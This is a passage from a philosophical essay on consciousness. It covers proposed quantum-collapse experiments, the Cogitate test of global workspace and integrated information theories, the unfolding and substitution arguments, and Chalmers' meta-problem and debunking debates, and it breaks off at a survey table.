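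In the simplest version of the theory that consciousness collapses the quantum wave function, a conscious state can never be in a superposition. Chalmers and McQueen reject this version because of the quantum Zeno effect, in which constant measurement stops a system from changing. If that version were true, consciousness could never have appeared in an unconscious universe, because the first step would have been a superposition of its presence and its absence. Their revised version allows such superpositions to last for a short time, and they concede that it is not clear what it would be like to be in one.

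### The proposed experiments

A system in a superposition can produce interference, a pattern like that of overlapping waves, and collapse destroys the pattern. Physicists can therefore put larger and larger systems into superpositions and check whether interference stops for a reason that standard quantum theory cannot explain. When Chalmers and McQueen wrote, the most complex objects that had shown interference were molecules of about 2,000 atoms. Kent would like physicists to try the experiment with viruses, and eventually with bacteria or larger creatures.

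Existing results rule out some combinations of views. Single particles routinely show interference, so if panpsychists are right that particles have experiences, those experiences do not make superpositions collapse quickly. Quantum computers could provide another test. Under integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, even two simple units that affect each other are slightly conscious. If a quantum computer held such a pair in a superposition of states that the theory links to different experiences, and interference appeared, then either the theory is false or consciousness does not cause rapid collapse. A quantum logic gate built in 2016 came close to this test, but information in it flowed in only one direction, so it probably is not conscious under the theory.

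In the most direct experiment, physicists would isolate a person completely from her surroundings, put her into a superposition of two conscious states and look for interference. If they found it, consciousness would not cause collapse, at least not quickly. If they found none, and could rule out every ordinary disturbance, they would have evidence that human beings do cause collapse. Chalmers and McQueen call this experiment "far-fetched" and suggest that a detailed simulation of a brain on a quantum computer might be more feasible. A simulation would not settle the matter if collapse depended on the brain's biology.

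Kent also proposes a new kind of Bell experiment. In a Bell experiment, physicists measure two linked particles far apart and find correlations too strong for the particles to have carried the outcomes with them. But if collapse requires a conscious observer, it may not have happened in past experiments until somebody looked at the results, and by then a signal could have passed between the two sides. To rule this out, two people would have to choose the measurements and see the outcomes before light could travel from one to the other. People need about a tenth of a second just to recognise an object, and light travels 30,000 kilometres in that time, so the two observers would have to be further apart than that, which is more than twice the diameter of the Earth.

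Kent put the chance that consciousness causes some departure from quantum theory at perhaps 15 per cent, and the chance that anyone will detect it within fifty years at 3 per cent. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, he puts the chance of new laws connected with consciousness at 20 per cent. These figures are one physicist's judgement, and he expects many of his colleagues to give lower ones. He argues that even a small chance justifies looking because the discovery would matter so much.

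### What a positive result would leave open

Suppose the experiment on a person succeeds and the interference is missing. Something about human beings then makes superpositions collapse, but it need not be experience. If a certain property of the brain always accompanies experience, that property might cause the collapse instead, and Chalmers and McQueen accept that no experiment could tell which of the two is responsible. They describe a "quantum zombie" world in which the brain property causes collapse directly and nobody has any experience. A quantum zombie would give the same interferometer result as a person, so the likelihood ratio is again 1.

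They give two reasons for preferring to credit experience. A basic law of collapse would then involve a basic property, and experience would have the causal role that most people assume it has. The first will appeal only to someone who already thinks experience is basic.

A new physical effect found only in conscious beings would weaken epiphenomenalism most, because people accept that view largely on the grounds that known physics seems to leave no causal role for experience. Epiphenomenalists could still attribute the effect to the brain property rather than to experience. Physicalists could do the same, as Chalmers and McQueen acknowledge, but they would have to accept a basic physical law about a complicated property of brains, unlike any law physicists now recognise. Papineau's argument from the effects of pain would also need a new defence, since it relies on causal closure. Kent thinks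 that the arguments for panpsychism and dualism lead us to expect new laws of this kind, but that is too broad, because Russellian monism leaves the laws of physics as they are and would not be undermined if physicists never found new ones.

In 2002 Chalmers suggested that such experiments might one day yield a test for the presence of consciousness, and Kent thinks there is a 15 per cent chance of new laws that would make a "consciousness meter" possible. We could learn a great deal about animals from such a device, provided we assume that whatever causes collapse in us is accompanied by experience in them.

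Discovering a new physical effect in conscious brains would not refute the premise that zombies are conceivable. Physicists would add the effect to P, the complete physical truth about the world, and we could still ask whether P entails that anyone is conscious. Chalmers argued in 1997 that we can subtract experience from any causal account, even an interactionist one. The neuroscientist John Eccles, for example, proposed that mental units called psychons act on the brain. We can describe everything psychons do without mentioning that they are experiences, just as we describe what electrons do. An interactionist may object that a psychon without experience is only a placeholder in the account. Chalmers finds this reasonable, but the objection is about what does the causing in our world. It does not show that a world with the same physical events and no experience is contradictory.

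## What experiments on consciousness do test

Experiments on quantum collapse test for a new physical effect. Most research on consciousness has a more modest aim, to find out what happens in the brain when someone has a particular experience. For this, a neuroscientist needs to know both what a person's brain is doing and what the person is experiencing, but her instruments measure only the brain.

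### The consciousness meter

In *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, Chalmers (1998) imagined a "consciousness meter" that would remove this difficulty. A neuroscientist would point it at a volunteer and read off his experiences while recording his brain activity. After enough trials, she would know which brain processes accompany which experiences. Chalmers thinks nobody can build such a meter, even in principle, because nobody can directly observe another person's experience.

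Researchers rely on bridging principles about which signs indicate experience, and they have to adopt these before the experiment. By far the most common sign is verbal report. If a volunteer says he sees a red light, researchers infer that he is having an experience of red. People are conscious of much more than they mention, so researchers can extend the principle to any information a person could report directly.

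Monkeys can't report anything in words, so work on them needs a broader principle. If a monkey could press a bar when a red light came on but could do nothing else with the information, Chalmers would suspect an unconscious connection. If it could use the information in many different ways, he would take it to be conscious of the light. He calls this global availability, and it is close to what he had called awareness in 1995. He then sets out the reasoning behind the search for the brain processes that go with consciousness:

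1. Consciousness goes with global availability.
2. Global availability goes with a certain neural process.
3. Therefore, consciousness goes with that neural process.

Only the second line comes from experiments. To test the first, researchers would need a way of detecting experience that did not depend on a bridging principle. Chalmers supports the first line from his own case, because he can usually talk about the things he is conscious of, point to them and act on them. He thinks reductionists need such a principle as much as he does. A type-A physicalist may say that the first line states what "conscious" means, but she too has to accept it before she can interpret any data.

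This method favours some theories from the start. Researchers who look for the process that makes information widely available will find something like Baars' global workspace, and Chalmers says the method almost forces some of Baars' ideas on them.

Relying on availability as a sign of consciousness also limits what researchers can do with a brain process once they have found it. Suppose that in every volunteer, availability goes with neurons firing 40 times a second. Producing the same rhythm in a test tube would give us no reason to think the test tube was conscious, because the rhythm mattered only as a sign of availability. Koch told New Scientist (2018) about a project to build a "consciousness-o-meter" that would send magnetic pulses into the brains of patients who cannot communicate. The device could be very useful for patients whose brains are much like those of people who can report,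 but a reading from an octopus would be harder to interpret.

### What a neural correlate is

A neural correlate of consciousness is the smallest set of neural states sufficient for a given experience. Chalmers (2000) explains this definition in *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?* The states need not be necessary, because two different brain systems might each be enough for pain. The set must be the smallest because the state of a person's whole brain is presumably sufficient for any experience she has, so identifying that state would be uninformative. The states need to be sufficient only in a brain that is otherwise working more or less normally, since hardly anyone thinks that a piece of visual cortex would produce visual experience outside the brain.

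Chalmers' main example is a series of experiments on monkeys by Nikos Logothetis and colleagues. They used binocular rivalry, in which each eye receives a different picture and people usually see one for a while, then the other. In Chalmers' simplified version, the researchers train a monkey to press one bar for horizontal stripes and another for vertical stripes. They then show horizontal stripes to one eye and vertical stripes to the other, and record individual neurons while the monkey presses the bars. The pictures stay the same throughout, so if a neuron's activity changes whenever the monkey switches bars, that activity doesn't depend only on what reaches the eyes.

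In the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, many neurons that respond to vertical stripes kept firing while the monkey pressed the bar for horizontal. Further along, in the inferior temporal cortex, the activity of nearly all the relevant neurons matched the bar the monkey pressed. This suggests that the neural correlate of seeing stripes lies in the inferior temporal cortex or beyond it.

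The researchers measured the monkeys' neural firing and bar presses. They assumed that a monkey pressing the bar for horizontal was experiencing horizontal stripes. The assumption is reasonable because people, whose visual systems are similar to monkeys', describe the same alternation, but the recordings would look the same if it were false.

### The Cogitate study

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which the Cogitate Consortium tested two theories against each other. The first is Dehaene's version of the global workspace theory, in which information becomes conscious when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, suddenly amplifies and broadcasts it. Dehaene calls this ignition. The second is Tononi's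 integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself. Tononi measures this power with a quantity called phi, and expects it to be highest in a region towards the back of the cortex.

Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on what each one predicted and what would count as failure. Researchers who were committed to neither theory then collected and analysed the data. Dehaene, Tononi, Koch and Chalmers all co-wrote the paper.

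The study had 256 participants. The researchers scanned 120 of them with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and recorded the brain's magnetic fields in another 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Everyone watched a series of faces, objects, letters and made-up letters, which faced left, right or forwards and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants looked for two targets, such as a particular face and a particular object, and could ignore everything else. This let the researchers study how the brain responded to pictures that people saw but didn't need for the task.

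| Question | Workspace prediction | Integrated information prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain carry information about what a person sees? | The prefrontal cortex carries it. | The back of the cortex carries it, and prefrontal recordings add nothing. | Both regions distinguished faces from objects. Only the back reliably distinguished which way a face was turned, and prefrontal recordings added nothing. |
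| What happens while a picture is on the screen? | The prefrontal cortex ignites when the picture appears and again when it disappears. | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture. | None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of responses. At the back, 25 of 657 electrodes followed the picture's duration. |
| Which areas work in step? | The prefrontal cortex briefly synchronises with areas specialised for faces or objects. | Those areas stay synchronised with early visual cortex. | The planned measure supported neither prediction. A further analysis found brief links, which suited workspace theory better. |

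Workspace theory failed most seriously when a picture disappeared and the predicted ignition was missing. A participant's experience clearly changes at that moment, so the workspace should have updated. Weak signals probably don't explain the missing ignition, because many prefrontal electrodes responded strongly when the same pictures appeared, and some visual areas responded when they disappeared. Integrated information theory passed the test of duration but failed the test of lasting synchrony, which its supporters had agreed was critical. The evidence for that failure is weaker, because only 12 electrodes were in early visual cortex.

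These results also depend on a bridging principle. The results on the direction of a face challenge the workspace theory only if participants experienced that direction. To check that people were conscious of the pictures they could ignore, the researchers gave a surprise memory test in a separate experiment. They therefore assumed that people had experienced what they could later remember.

Participants saw every picture clearly, so the study never compared seen pictures with unseen ones. One could object that it therefore tracked visual processing rather than consciousness. Ferrante and colleagues reply that they wanted to challenge the two theories, not to find the neural correlate of consciousness. If a theory requires ignition for every change in experience, a single change without ignition is a problem for it. Their reply seems right, as long as the recordings would have detected any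 ignition that occurred.

### How people have responded

The consortium announced its first results in New York in June 2023. In *Finding the Neural Correlates of Consciousness Is Still a Good Bet* (Nautilus, 2023), the neuroscientist Anil Seth praised the collaboration but said that it had not tested the core claims of either theory. The consortium largely agrees in its 2025 paper. It tested each theory's claims about where in the brain consciousness occurs, because current methods can hardly test the mathematics of phi or the general idea of a workspace. It accepts that a theorist could respond by changing the proposed location and keeping the core claims.

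*Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that supporters of workspace theory have since published their own reading of the data. It argues that the study reveals more about the measurements than about the theories. The consortium has released data for others to analyse, including the magnetic recordings described in *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Researchers can record individual neurons much more widely in animals, but animals cannot give verbal reports.

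None of these results bears directly on the hard problem. If workspace theory had passed every test, we would have good evidence that ignition accompanies experience in humans, but we could still ask why it does. Chalmers says that the method "assumes a relation between availability and consciousness", so it cannot explain that relation. The failures do not support his view either, since a theory can be wrong about the prefrontal cortex whether or not physicalism is true. But the results do matter to the search for psychophysical laws. A law that tied experience to ignition would have to explain how people noticed a picture disappearing when no ignition occurred.

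### The bet between Koch and Chalmers

The first Cogitate results also settled a bet. In June 1998, during a conference in Bremen, Koch bet Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find the neural correlate of consciousness within 25 years. Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled* describes the bet as being about a "clear" neural pattern, but the original terms were narrower. Twenty years later neither man could remember them. Per Snaprud, a Swedish journalist, had taped an interview with Chalmers the day after the bet. On the tape, Chalmers says that Koch had to find "a small set of neurons characterised by a small list of intrinsic properties". He thought they had said fewer than ten. An intrinsic property might be the way a neuron fires or which of its genes are active.

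When New Scientist brought Koch and Chalmers together in 2018, Koch favoured integrated information theory and suggested that the connections between neurons at the back of the cortex might count. Chalmers objected that phi is a property of a network, not of particular neurons. Koch admitted he was unlikely to win their bet.

Koch conceded the bet to Chalmers on stage in New York in 2023. In WYSO's *A 25 year-old bet on human consciousness gets settled* (2023), a radio interview with both men, Koch explained that researchers still disagreed about where the neural correlates of consciousness are and when they are active. The two men had therefore settled a looser question than the one recorded on tape, which was about a small set of special neurons. Koch would have lost on that question too, because researchers had not agreed on any neural correlate.

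The bet was never about the hard problem, although some people took the result as a defeat for science on it. Chalmers told the interviewer that the bet concerned only correlation, and Koch agreed that he had expected the hard problem to take longer than 25 years. Chalmers had bet against him because the brain and consciousness are both very complicated, which is a reason to expect slow progress on any problem about the brain. According to Seth, Koch was keen to repeat the bet.

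### Two machines that give the same answers

Better recordings would help with the disagreements over Cogitate, but another worry about testing theories of consciousness would remain even if we knew everything about a system's internal workings.

Suppose two small machines each receive three signals in a row, and every signal is either a flash or no flash. Each machine then displays "odd" or "even", depending on the number of flashes.

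- **The looped machine** has two units. One stores whether the count so far is odd or even. The other combines this with the next signal and sends the result back to the first.
- **The one-way machine** stores the three signals side by side. One unit combines the first two, and another combines the result with the third. Nothing travels back.

If the signals are flash, no flash, flash, both machines display "even". Their displays also match for the other seven possible sequences, so nobody could tell the machines apart without opening them.

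*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) examines theories that identify consciousness with a particular pattern of causal connections. According to integrated information theory, a network with feedback loops is at least slightly conscious because it has some phi, the theory's measure of consciousness, while a one-way network has no phi and is not conscious. Mathematicians have proved that one-way networks can imitate looped networks as closely as we like, though they often need many more units. So if a looped network could say "I see a cat" whenever a person would, some one-way network could say it on the same occasions.

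The argument has four premises:

1. Scientific tests of consciousness rely on people's reports, or on measurements that go with those reports.
2. For any looped system, there is a one-way system with the same inputs and outputs.
3. No experiment can tell the two apart unless it measures their internal workings.
4. We cannot treat any internal process as a sign of consciousness in advance, because we are trying to find out which processes matter.

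Doerig and colleagues conclude that supporters of integrated information theory must either accept that the one-way system is conscious, which makes their theory false, or insist that it isn't, which no experiment can support and which puts their position outside science. The paper gives the example of a woman whose surgeon replaces the looped networks that process sound in her brain with a one-way implant. The implant sends the rest of her brain the same signals, so she still says that drizzling rain is music to her ears, but according to the theory, her experience of sound may have changed or vanished.

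A neuroscientist can see which of the two systems has loops, but not whether the loops matter for consciousness. Because the systems differ physically, unlike a zombie and its conscious twin, someone who thinks zombies are contradictory can still accept this argument.

Supporters of integrated information theory already agree that two systems can behave alike and differ in experience. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) explains that they take consciousness to depend on what a system is in causal terms, not on what it does. Some critics of the argument reject the fourth premise. They might say that if phi matched people's reports in a great many experiments, we could use it to judge a system whose reports we doubted. Chalmers' test tube suggests a problem. We would trust phi because it had matched reports, so it is unclear what we could learn from it when the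 two disagree.

Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) argue in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that if experience can vary while reports stay the same, we cannot trust reports of experience. Integrated information theory starts from what people find in their own experience, so supporters who accept that possibility would undermine their own starting point.

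Despite these objections, Doerig and colleagues allow that phi may be a good marker of consciousness in people, because a brain has to fit inside a skull and loops save space. The argument counts mainly against applying the theory to systems built very differently from us.

### Why the problem may affect every theory

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that the problem extends beyond theories about loops. To test any theory, a researcher predicts a system's experience from its internal workings and compares that prediction with the experience she infers from the system's reports. If the two disagree, one of them is wrong.

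Suppose two machines both report seeing a cat, but one has feedback loops and the other passes signals only forward. The table compares a theory that experience requires such loops with a theory that a system experiences whatever it reports.

| | Looped machine | One-way machine |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher infers from the report | It experiences a cat. | It experiences a cat. |
| What the loop theory predicts | It experiences a cat. | It experiences nothing. |
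| What the report theory predicts | It experiences a cat. | It experiences a cat. |

The loop theory contradicts the inference about the one-way machine. Kleiner and Hoel prove that the same conflict arises for every theory that makes more than one prediction, if a system's internal workings can vary freely while its reports stay the same. For every possible report, some system will give that report while the theory predicts a different experience from the one inferred from it. They call this the substitution argument, because the researcher substitutes one system for another. So either the theory is already false or no report is a reliable guide to experience.

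The report theory avoids this trouble, but only because its predictions could never conflict with a report, so an experiment could add nothing to it. Kleiner and Hoel suggest that workspace theory may have this fault too, if being in the workspace just means being available for report. The Cogitate study shows that Dehaene's version does not, because its claims about the prefrontal cortex could fail a test, and some of them did. If his supporters respond by dropping those claims and keeping only availability for report, they will move closer to a theory that no experiment could refute.

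Physicists can calculate a gas's temperature from the motion of its molecules and then check the answer with a thermometer, which responds to the temperature itself. In consciousness research, by contrast, the brain scan and the subject's report both come from the same physical system. Kleiner and Hoel assume, as most neuroscientists do, that experience makes no separate contribution to either. Interactionists would reject this assumption.

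One response is to test theories only on human beings, so that a machine's reports don't count. Kleiner and Hoel answer that we would then have to ignore an animal writhing in pain if our theory said it felt none. But a researcher could instead give some weight to an animal's behaviour and less to a machine's. Chalmers' own principle about global availability was meant for familiar systems such as humans and other primates. Still, anyone who weighs reports in this way has to judge which similarities matter, and that judgement cannot come from the experiments.

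*No Substitute for Functionalism* (Ganesh, 2020) argues that the substitution argument fails against a broad class of theories that tie consciousness to functions, because no suitable substitutes exist for them. Hoel has since replied to an objection of this kind, saying that no experiment could refute a theory whose predictions must always change together with the reports.

Hoel (2026) argues in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* that no testable and informative theory could count today's language models as conscious, because a table of inputs and outputs could replace any of them. His argument assumes that the true theory of consciousness is testable, and nothing guarantees that.

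Chalmers could accept or deny that both machines are conscious without giving up his principle of organisational invariance, because the looped and one-way networks are organised differently.

### Seth's "real problem"

Seth agrees that finding the neural correlates will not by itself explain how consciousness happens. But he thinks scientists can do more than match brain states with reports, without having to tackle the hard problem directly. He proposes that they work on what he calls the real problem, which is to explain, predict and control the properties of experience in terms of processes in the brain and body.

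A coffee mug looks like a solid object with a back that you cannot see, whereas a mood does not seem to have a back. Seth proposes that the brain constantly predicts how the signals from the eyes would change if you moved your head or turned the mug, but makes no such predictions about a mood. If he is right, a virtual mug that responded wrongly to your movements should look less like a real object, and researchers can test that. This explanation goes further than finding a correlate because it gives a reason why this process should go with this kind of experience and not another.

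Seth hopes that the hard problem will fade as such explanations accumulate. He compares it with the question of what makes things alive, which stopped seeming mysterious once biologists had explained metabolism, reproduction and the other properties of living things. Dennett used the same history to argue that there had never been a further question about life. Seth needs only the weaker claim that we cannot yet tell how mysterious consciousness will seem once we understand its properties much better.

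Chalmers objected to this kind of programme in 1995, long before Seth proposed his, saying that explaining the structure of experience takes the existence of experience for granted. Seth's account may explain why a mug looks solid to someone who already has visual experiences, but not why predicting the signals from a mug should come with any experience. A robot could make the same predictions, and we could still ask whether the mug looked like anything to it.

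The reply refutes the claim that the real problem and the hard problem are the same. Seth does not make that claim, and Chalmers accepts that work on the brain may one day lead someone to the missing insight. They disagree about what it would mean if the hard problem faded. People can stop asking a question because they have answered it, seen that it was confused, or become interested in something else. If the hard problem does fade, Seth will still have to show that people did not just become interested in something else.

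## What it means that a zombie would also say it is conscious

Nearly all research on consciousness relies on what people report, and a zombie would give the same reports. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers imagines his zombie twin at a computer, writing chapter after chapter on the mysteries of consciousness. The twin says he loves deep greens and purples. He argues with zombie materialists, who are right about their world. He also pities a zombie twin of his own, who talks about consciousness but has none.

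The twin lives in another possible world, but he creates a difficulty for people in this one:

1. The twin says "I am conscious" and writes books on the hard problem.
2. Physical causes fully explain his words, since his world contains nothing else.
3. The same physical causes operate in Chalmers.
4. So they also explain why Chalmers says he is conscious, and the explanation does not need his experience.

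Chalmers calls this the paradox of phenomenal judgment and considers it the greatest tension in views like his own. He uses "judgment" to mean whatever a person and their zombie twin have in common when both say the same thing about experience, including the tendency to say it.

Chalmers accepts that we can explain most behaviour without experience. Someone reaches for a red book because her visual system has located it. Her judgment "That's red!" isn't a problem either, because it is about the book. The problem is explaining judgments about experience itself, such as "I'm having a red sensation now" and "Sensations are mysterious". When people correctly judge that there are stars, the stars are part of the reason they think so. Likewise, we would expect experience to be part of the reason people say they have it.

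Chalmers denies that every high-level explanation has this problem. A physiologist could explain a man's actions neuron by neuron without mentioning his memory, but this would not make memory irrelevant, because the facts about memory follow from the facts about neurons. The physiologist has included memory without naming it. Similarly, someone who explains a man's behaviour by saying that he is male and unmarried has not left out the fact that he is a bachelor. Chalmers cannot defend experience in this way, because he holds that the facts about experience do not follow from the physical facts.

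The paradox depends on four claims:

- Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
- Someone who knew all the physical facts could work out what people judge and say about consciousness.
- She could not work out that anyone is conscious.
- We know that we are conscious.

Interactionists reject the first claim. Type-A physicalists reject the third or, if they are illusionists, the fourth. Chalmers thought all four were probably true and that we should learn to live with them. He doubted that interactionism helps, because we can leave experience out of an interactionist's causal account too. Type-B physicalists and Russellian monists can say that experience causes our words. But they also find zombies conceivable, and we could explain a zombie's words without mentioning experience.

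### A belief partly made of experience

Chalmers answers that a belief about experience can contain more than the judgment that goes with it. In *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, Chalmers (2003) calls such beliefs phenomenal beliefs. *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument* gives the example of someone who looks at a red apple, attends to her experience and thinks that it has a certain quality. She can think of the quality as what people call a "red experience", or directly, as the quality she is experiencing now. On Chalmers' view, when she thinks of it directly, the experience is part of what she believes.

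Chalmers' zombie twin says what Chalmers says, and his judgment has the same effects on his behaviour, but he does not have the same belief. Chalmers' belief about his experience includes the experience itself, much as a draper's catalogue might include a piece of cloth beside the words "in this shade". The twin's belief is like a copy of the catalogue that has the same words beside a blank space.

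If this is right, physical causes explain our words and judgments but only part of our beliefs, which are what can amount to knowledge. Chalmers adds that having an experience is what justifies a belief about it, however the belief came about. He admits that experience still seems irrelevant to the sounds people make when they talk about it and to the movements of his fingers as he types, which he finds puzzling.

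Chalmers' zombie twin would publish the same defence, writing that his belief contains an experience of red and that his own zombie twin's belief does not. The twin would be wrong, but this does not show that Chalmers is wrong, just as a sober man need not doubt himself because a drunk man insists in the same words that he is sober. But a sober man would often speak and reason differently if he were drunk, whereas Chalmers would have written every sentence of his defence even if he had no experience. So even if his experience gives him evidence that his twin lacks, it is hard to see how that evidence affects what he writes, and the fact that he wrote it gives nobody else a reason to believe him.

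The philosopher Tim Bayne also questions whether the defence gives Chalmers the certainty he wants. Chalmers argues that knowledge of our own consciousness cannot rest on a merely reliable connection between experience and belief, because we are certain that we are conscious but could never be certain that the connection held. He therefore appeals to acquaintance, the direct contact we have with an experience by having it. Bayne objects that acquaintance leaves the same room for doubt, because the zombie twin also judges that he is acquainted with his experiences and is just as sure of it.

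### The meta-problem

In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) turns the difficulty into a research question by asking why people think there is a hard problem at all. He uses "problem intuitions" to mean our dispositions to judge and say, for example, that brain processes cannot explain pain, consciousness is not physical, Mary learns something when she first sees red, or a physical duplicate of a person might feel nothing. Solving the meta-problem requires explaining these intuitions without mentioning consciousness, or showing that nobody can. An explanation that mentioned consciousness would assume what illusionists deny.

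The meta-problem is one of the easy problems, because it is about why people behave in a certain way. Psychologists and neuroscientists can therefore do experiments on it.

In his 1996 book, Chalmers suggested that engineers might produce such intuitions without trying. Suppose they build a robot that can see, reason and talk, but have no reason to give it access to the states of its own sensors. If we ask how it knows there is a red tricycle in front of it, it says that it sees one. If we ask how it knows that it sees one, it says that it just does. A robot that could reflect on this might begin to wonder why red looks the way it does.

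Lack of access cannot be the whole explanation. The philosopher David Armstrong compared our intuitions to a stage illusion in which a cloth hides a woman's head, making her seem headless. He suggested that we similarly fail to notice that our experiences are brain processes, and so think we notice that they are not. Chalmers objects that we often fail to see someone's head without taking her to be headless. You also know that you believe Canberra is in Australia without knowing how your brain stores this belief, but the belief does not seem mysterious in the way that pain does.

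The philosopher Derk Pereboom compares introspection to colour vision. The surface of an apple reflects light in a complicated way, but the visual system represents it as having one simple quality, which makes it easy to compare with other surfaces. Perhaps introspection represents brain states as having simple qualities for the same reason. But people accept that colours are an illusion far more readily than they accept that pain is, the difficulty Kammerer raised for illusionists. Chalmers thinks the most promising account combines several of these ideas. On this account, the brain represents us as being simply aware of simple qualities, and also gives us the sense that we are directly acquainted with them. He concedes that this is closer to a fuller description of the intuitions than to an explanation.

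Programmers can test such accounts by writing programs that implement them. Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris wrote a small program, based partly on Chalmers' ideas, whose reports resemble ours in some respects. Most people would deny that such a simple program is conscious. Chalmers concludes that we should be careful about treating a machine as conscious just because it seems puzzled by consciousness.

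### How an answer could count against a theory

It would be very strange if a mechanism were the basis of consciousness but had little to do with why people say they are conscious. Chalmers therefore challenges every theorist who thinks consciousness is real to show how their proposed mechanism helps produce our judgments about consciousness.

Integrated information theory has trouble explaining why people report being conscious. A simulation with no phi could make all the same reports as a system with high phi, so it is unclear what phi contributes to them. Workspace theorists can at least say that people report only information that is widely available in the brain, but they have yet to explain why anyone finds that information puzzling.

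Experiments can bear indirectly on the hard problem by helping to explain why people say that pain could not be physical. Suppose neuroscientists found the process that makes people say this, and it worked the same way whether or not the prefrontal cortex ignited. Supporters of workspace theory would then have to explain why ignition, if it is the basis of consciousness, has so little to do with what people say about consciousness.

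White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, expects no help from such work. He argues that each of the main positions on the hard problem can explain in its own way why people report a problem, and that we cannot tell which explanation is correct. His argument seems right about the choice between illusionism and its rivals, since both could accept the same mechanism for these reports. It is less convincing about the choice between different mechanisms, which may predict different reports.

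### The debunking argument

Suppose a man believes it is raining, and then learns that a hypnotist made him believe it. It may be raining all the same, but he no longer has a reason to think so. Philosophers call an argument of this kind a debunking argument. Chalmers states one about consciousness:

1. There is a correct explanation of our beliefs about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
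2. If there is such an explanation, those beliefs are not justified.
3. Therefore, our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

Illusionists can use the zombie's claim to be conscious to support their view. If we would believe in felt qualities whether or not they existed, our belief is no evidence that they exist, and it is simpler to suppose that they do not. Chalmers regards such debunking arguments as the best case for illusionism, and says he would be an illusionist if he were a materialist.

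In 1996 Chalmers compared the argument with one about religion. Atheists can attribute the widespread belief in gods to people's insecurity and their need for a shared way to express spiritual feelings and emotions. Chalmers finds this argument against gods powerful because people believed in them largely to explain other things, such as the order of nature. Belief in pain is different, because nobody came to it to explain why people wince.

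By 2018 he had three replies:

- **Beliefs are not just judgments.** A solution to the meta-problem would explain our words and judgments. If experience is part of our beliefs about it, no explanation of those beliefs is independent of experience.
- **Justification need not depend on causes.** If acquaintance justifies the beliefs, their causal history does not matter, as long as it leaves the acquaintance intact.
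- **"Independent" has more than one meaning.** A neuroscientist could explain why you believe there is a table in front of you by describing only your brain. She would not have mentioned the table, but the table still caused your belief. Similarly, experience could be what carries out the processes that produce our judgments, even if we can describe those processes without mentioning it.

Interactionists, Russellian monists and some physicalists can use the last reply, but epiphenomenalists cannot, because they deny that experience causes anything physical. Chalmers thinks any one of the three replies is enough to stop the argument. The first two do little to address a related worry. If our judgments about experience can be explained without experience, their truth looks like a coincidence. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky mocked epiphenomenalism on these grounds in 2008. He said that on Chalmers'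 theory, a "deranged outer Chalmers" writes papers for no valid reason, and they turn out to be right by a separate miracle.

Even the third reply involves some luck, since something other than experience might have carried out the same processes. Chalmers accepts this and says that realists need to show why those processes are by their nature grounded in consciousness, which nobody has done. According to Closer To Truth's *meta problem of consciousness*, about a quarter of the commentaries on his paper were about illusionism and debunking. He answered them in a separate article, *Debunking arguments for illusionism about consciousness* (2020).

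Chalmers' own argument against illusionism is that people sometimes feel pain, and if illusionism were true, nobody would. He models it on an argument by the philosopher G. E. Moore, who held up his hands to prove that there is a world outside the mind. Chalmers grants that his disbelief in illusionism is no evidence against it, since illusionists predict that disbelief, and says the evidence is the pain itself. *How can you be so sure?* (2022) replies that people who argue this way cannot show that their premise about pain has the kind of support they need. This reply will not persuade someone who already accepts that we are acquainted with our pains, nor will Chalmers' argument persuade a convinced illusionist.

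### Dualists from the start

Papineau (2019), in *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'*, complains that this debate ignores what most philosophers of mind believe, which is that consciousness exists, that it is physical, and that people are mistaken when it strikes them as something more than physical.

Papineau noticed a surprising gap in Chalmers' list of possible explanations. For more than twenty years, Chalmers had said that the hard problem arises because nobody can deduce the facts about experience from the physical facts, so one would expect him to explain the intuitions the same way. He did not, and Papineau is glad. Philosophers cannot agree whether the facts about water follow from physics, so ordinary people are unlikely to be puzzled about the brain because they have noticed that the facts about experience, in particular, do not.

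Papineau thinks that people are dualists before they meet any argument, and that this is why they ask how the brain "gives rise to" experience. The phrase implies two separate things, as when fire gives rise to smoke. H2O does not give rise to water, because it is water. In 1983 Levine traced the puzzlement to the missing deduction, but by 2004 he held a view similar to Papineau's. On this view, psychologists have to explain why people are dualists, and Papineau allows that several causes may work together.

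On this view, pain is a brain state and can cause us to say that we are in pain, so it is no coincidence that what we say is true. Only the further judgment that pain is not physical is false. Chalmers objects that the hard problem remains even if we drop this judgment, because it requires only that there is something it is like to be us. Papineau answers that if the problem is just that we cannot deduce experience from physics, physicalists have always accepted that we cannot, but denied that this shows anything to be non-physical.

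If Papineau is right, people's puzzlement is poor evidence for dualism. He accepts that zombies are conceivable, but his account may also help type-A physicalists argue that they only seem so. People who were dualists from the start would find zombies easy to conceive of, whether or not the idea contains a contradiction.

### What ordinary people say

Chalmers assumed that problem intuitions are widespread, and asked researchers to check. In *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, Díaz tested this with four online surveys of paid volunteers. In the first three, people rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). One was that activity in a particular brain region fully explains the properties of pain, and the other was that the feeling of pain is just that activity. The table gives the share who chose 4 or more.

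| Participants | What they read first | Activity fully explains pain | Pain is just the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | Findings that link kinds of pain with activity in the region | 81% | 79% |
| 64 | The same findings, half of them, or nothing | 81% | 77% |
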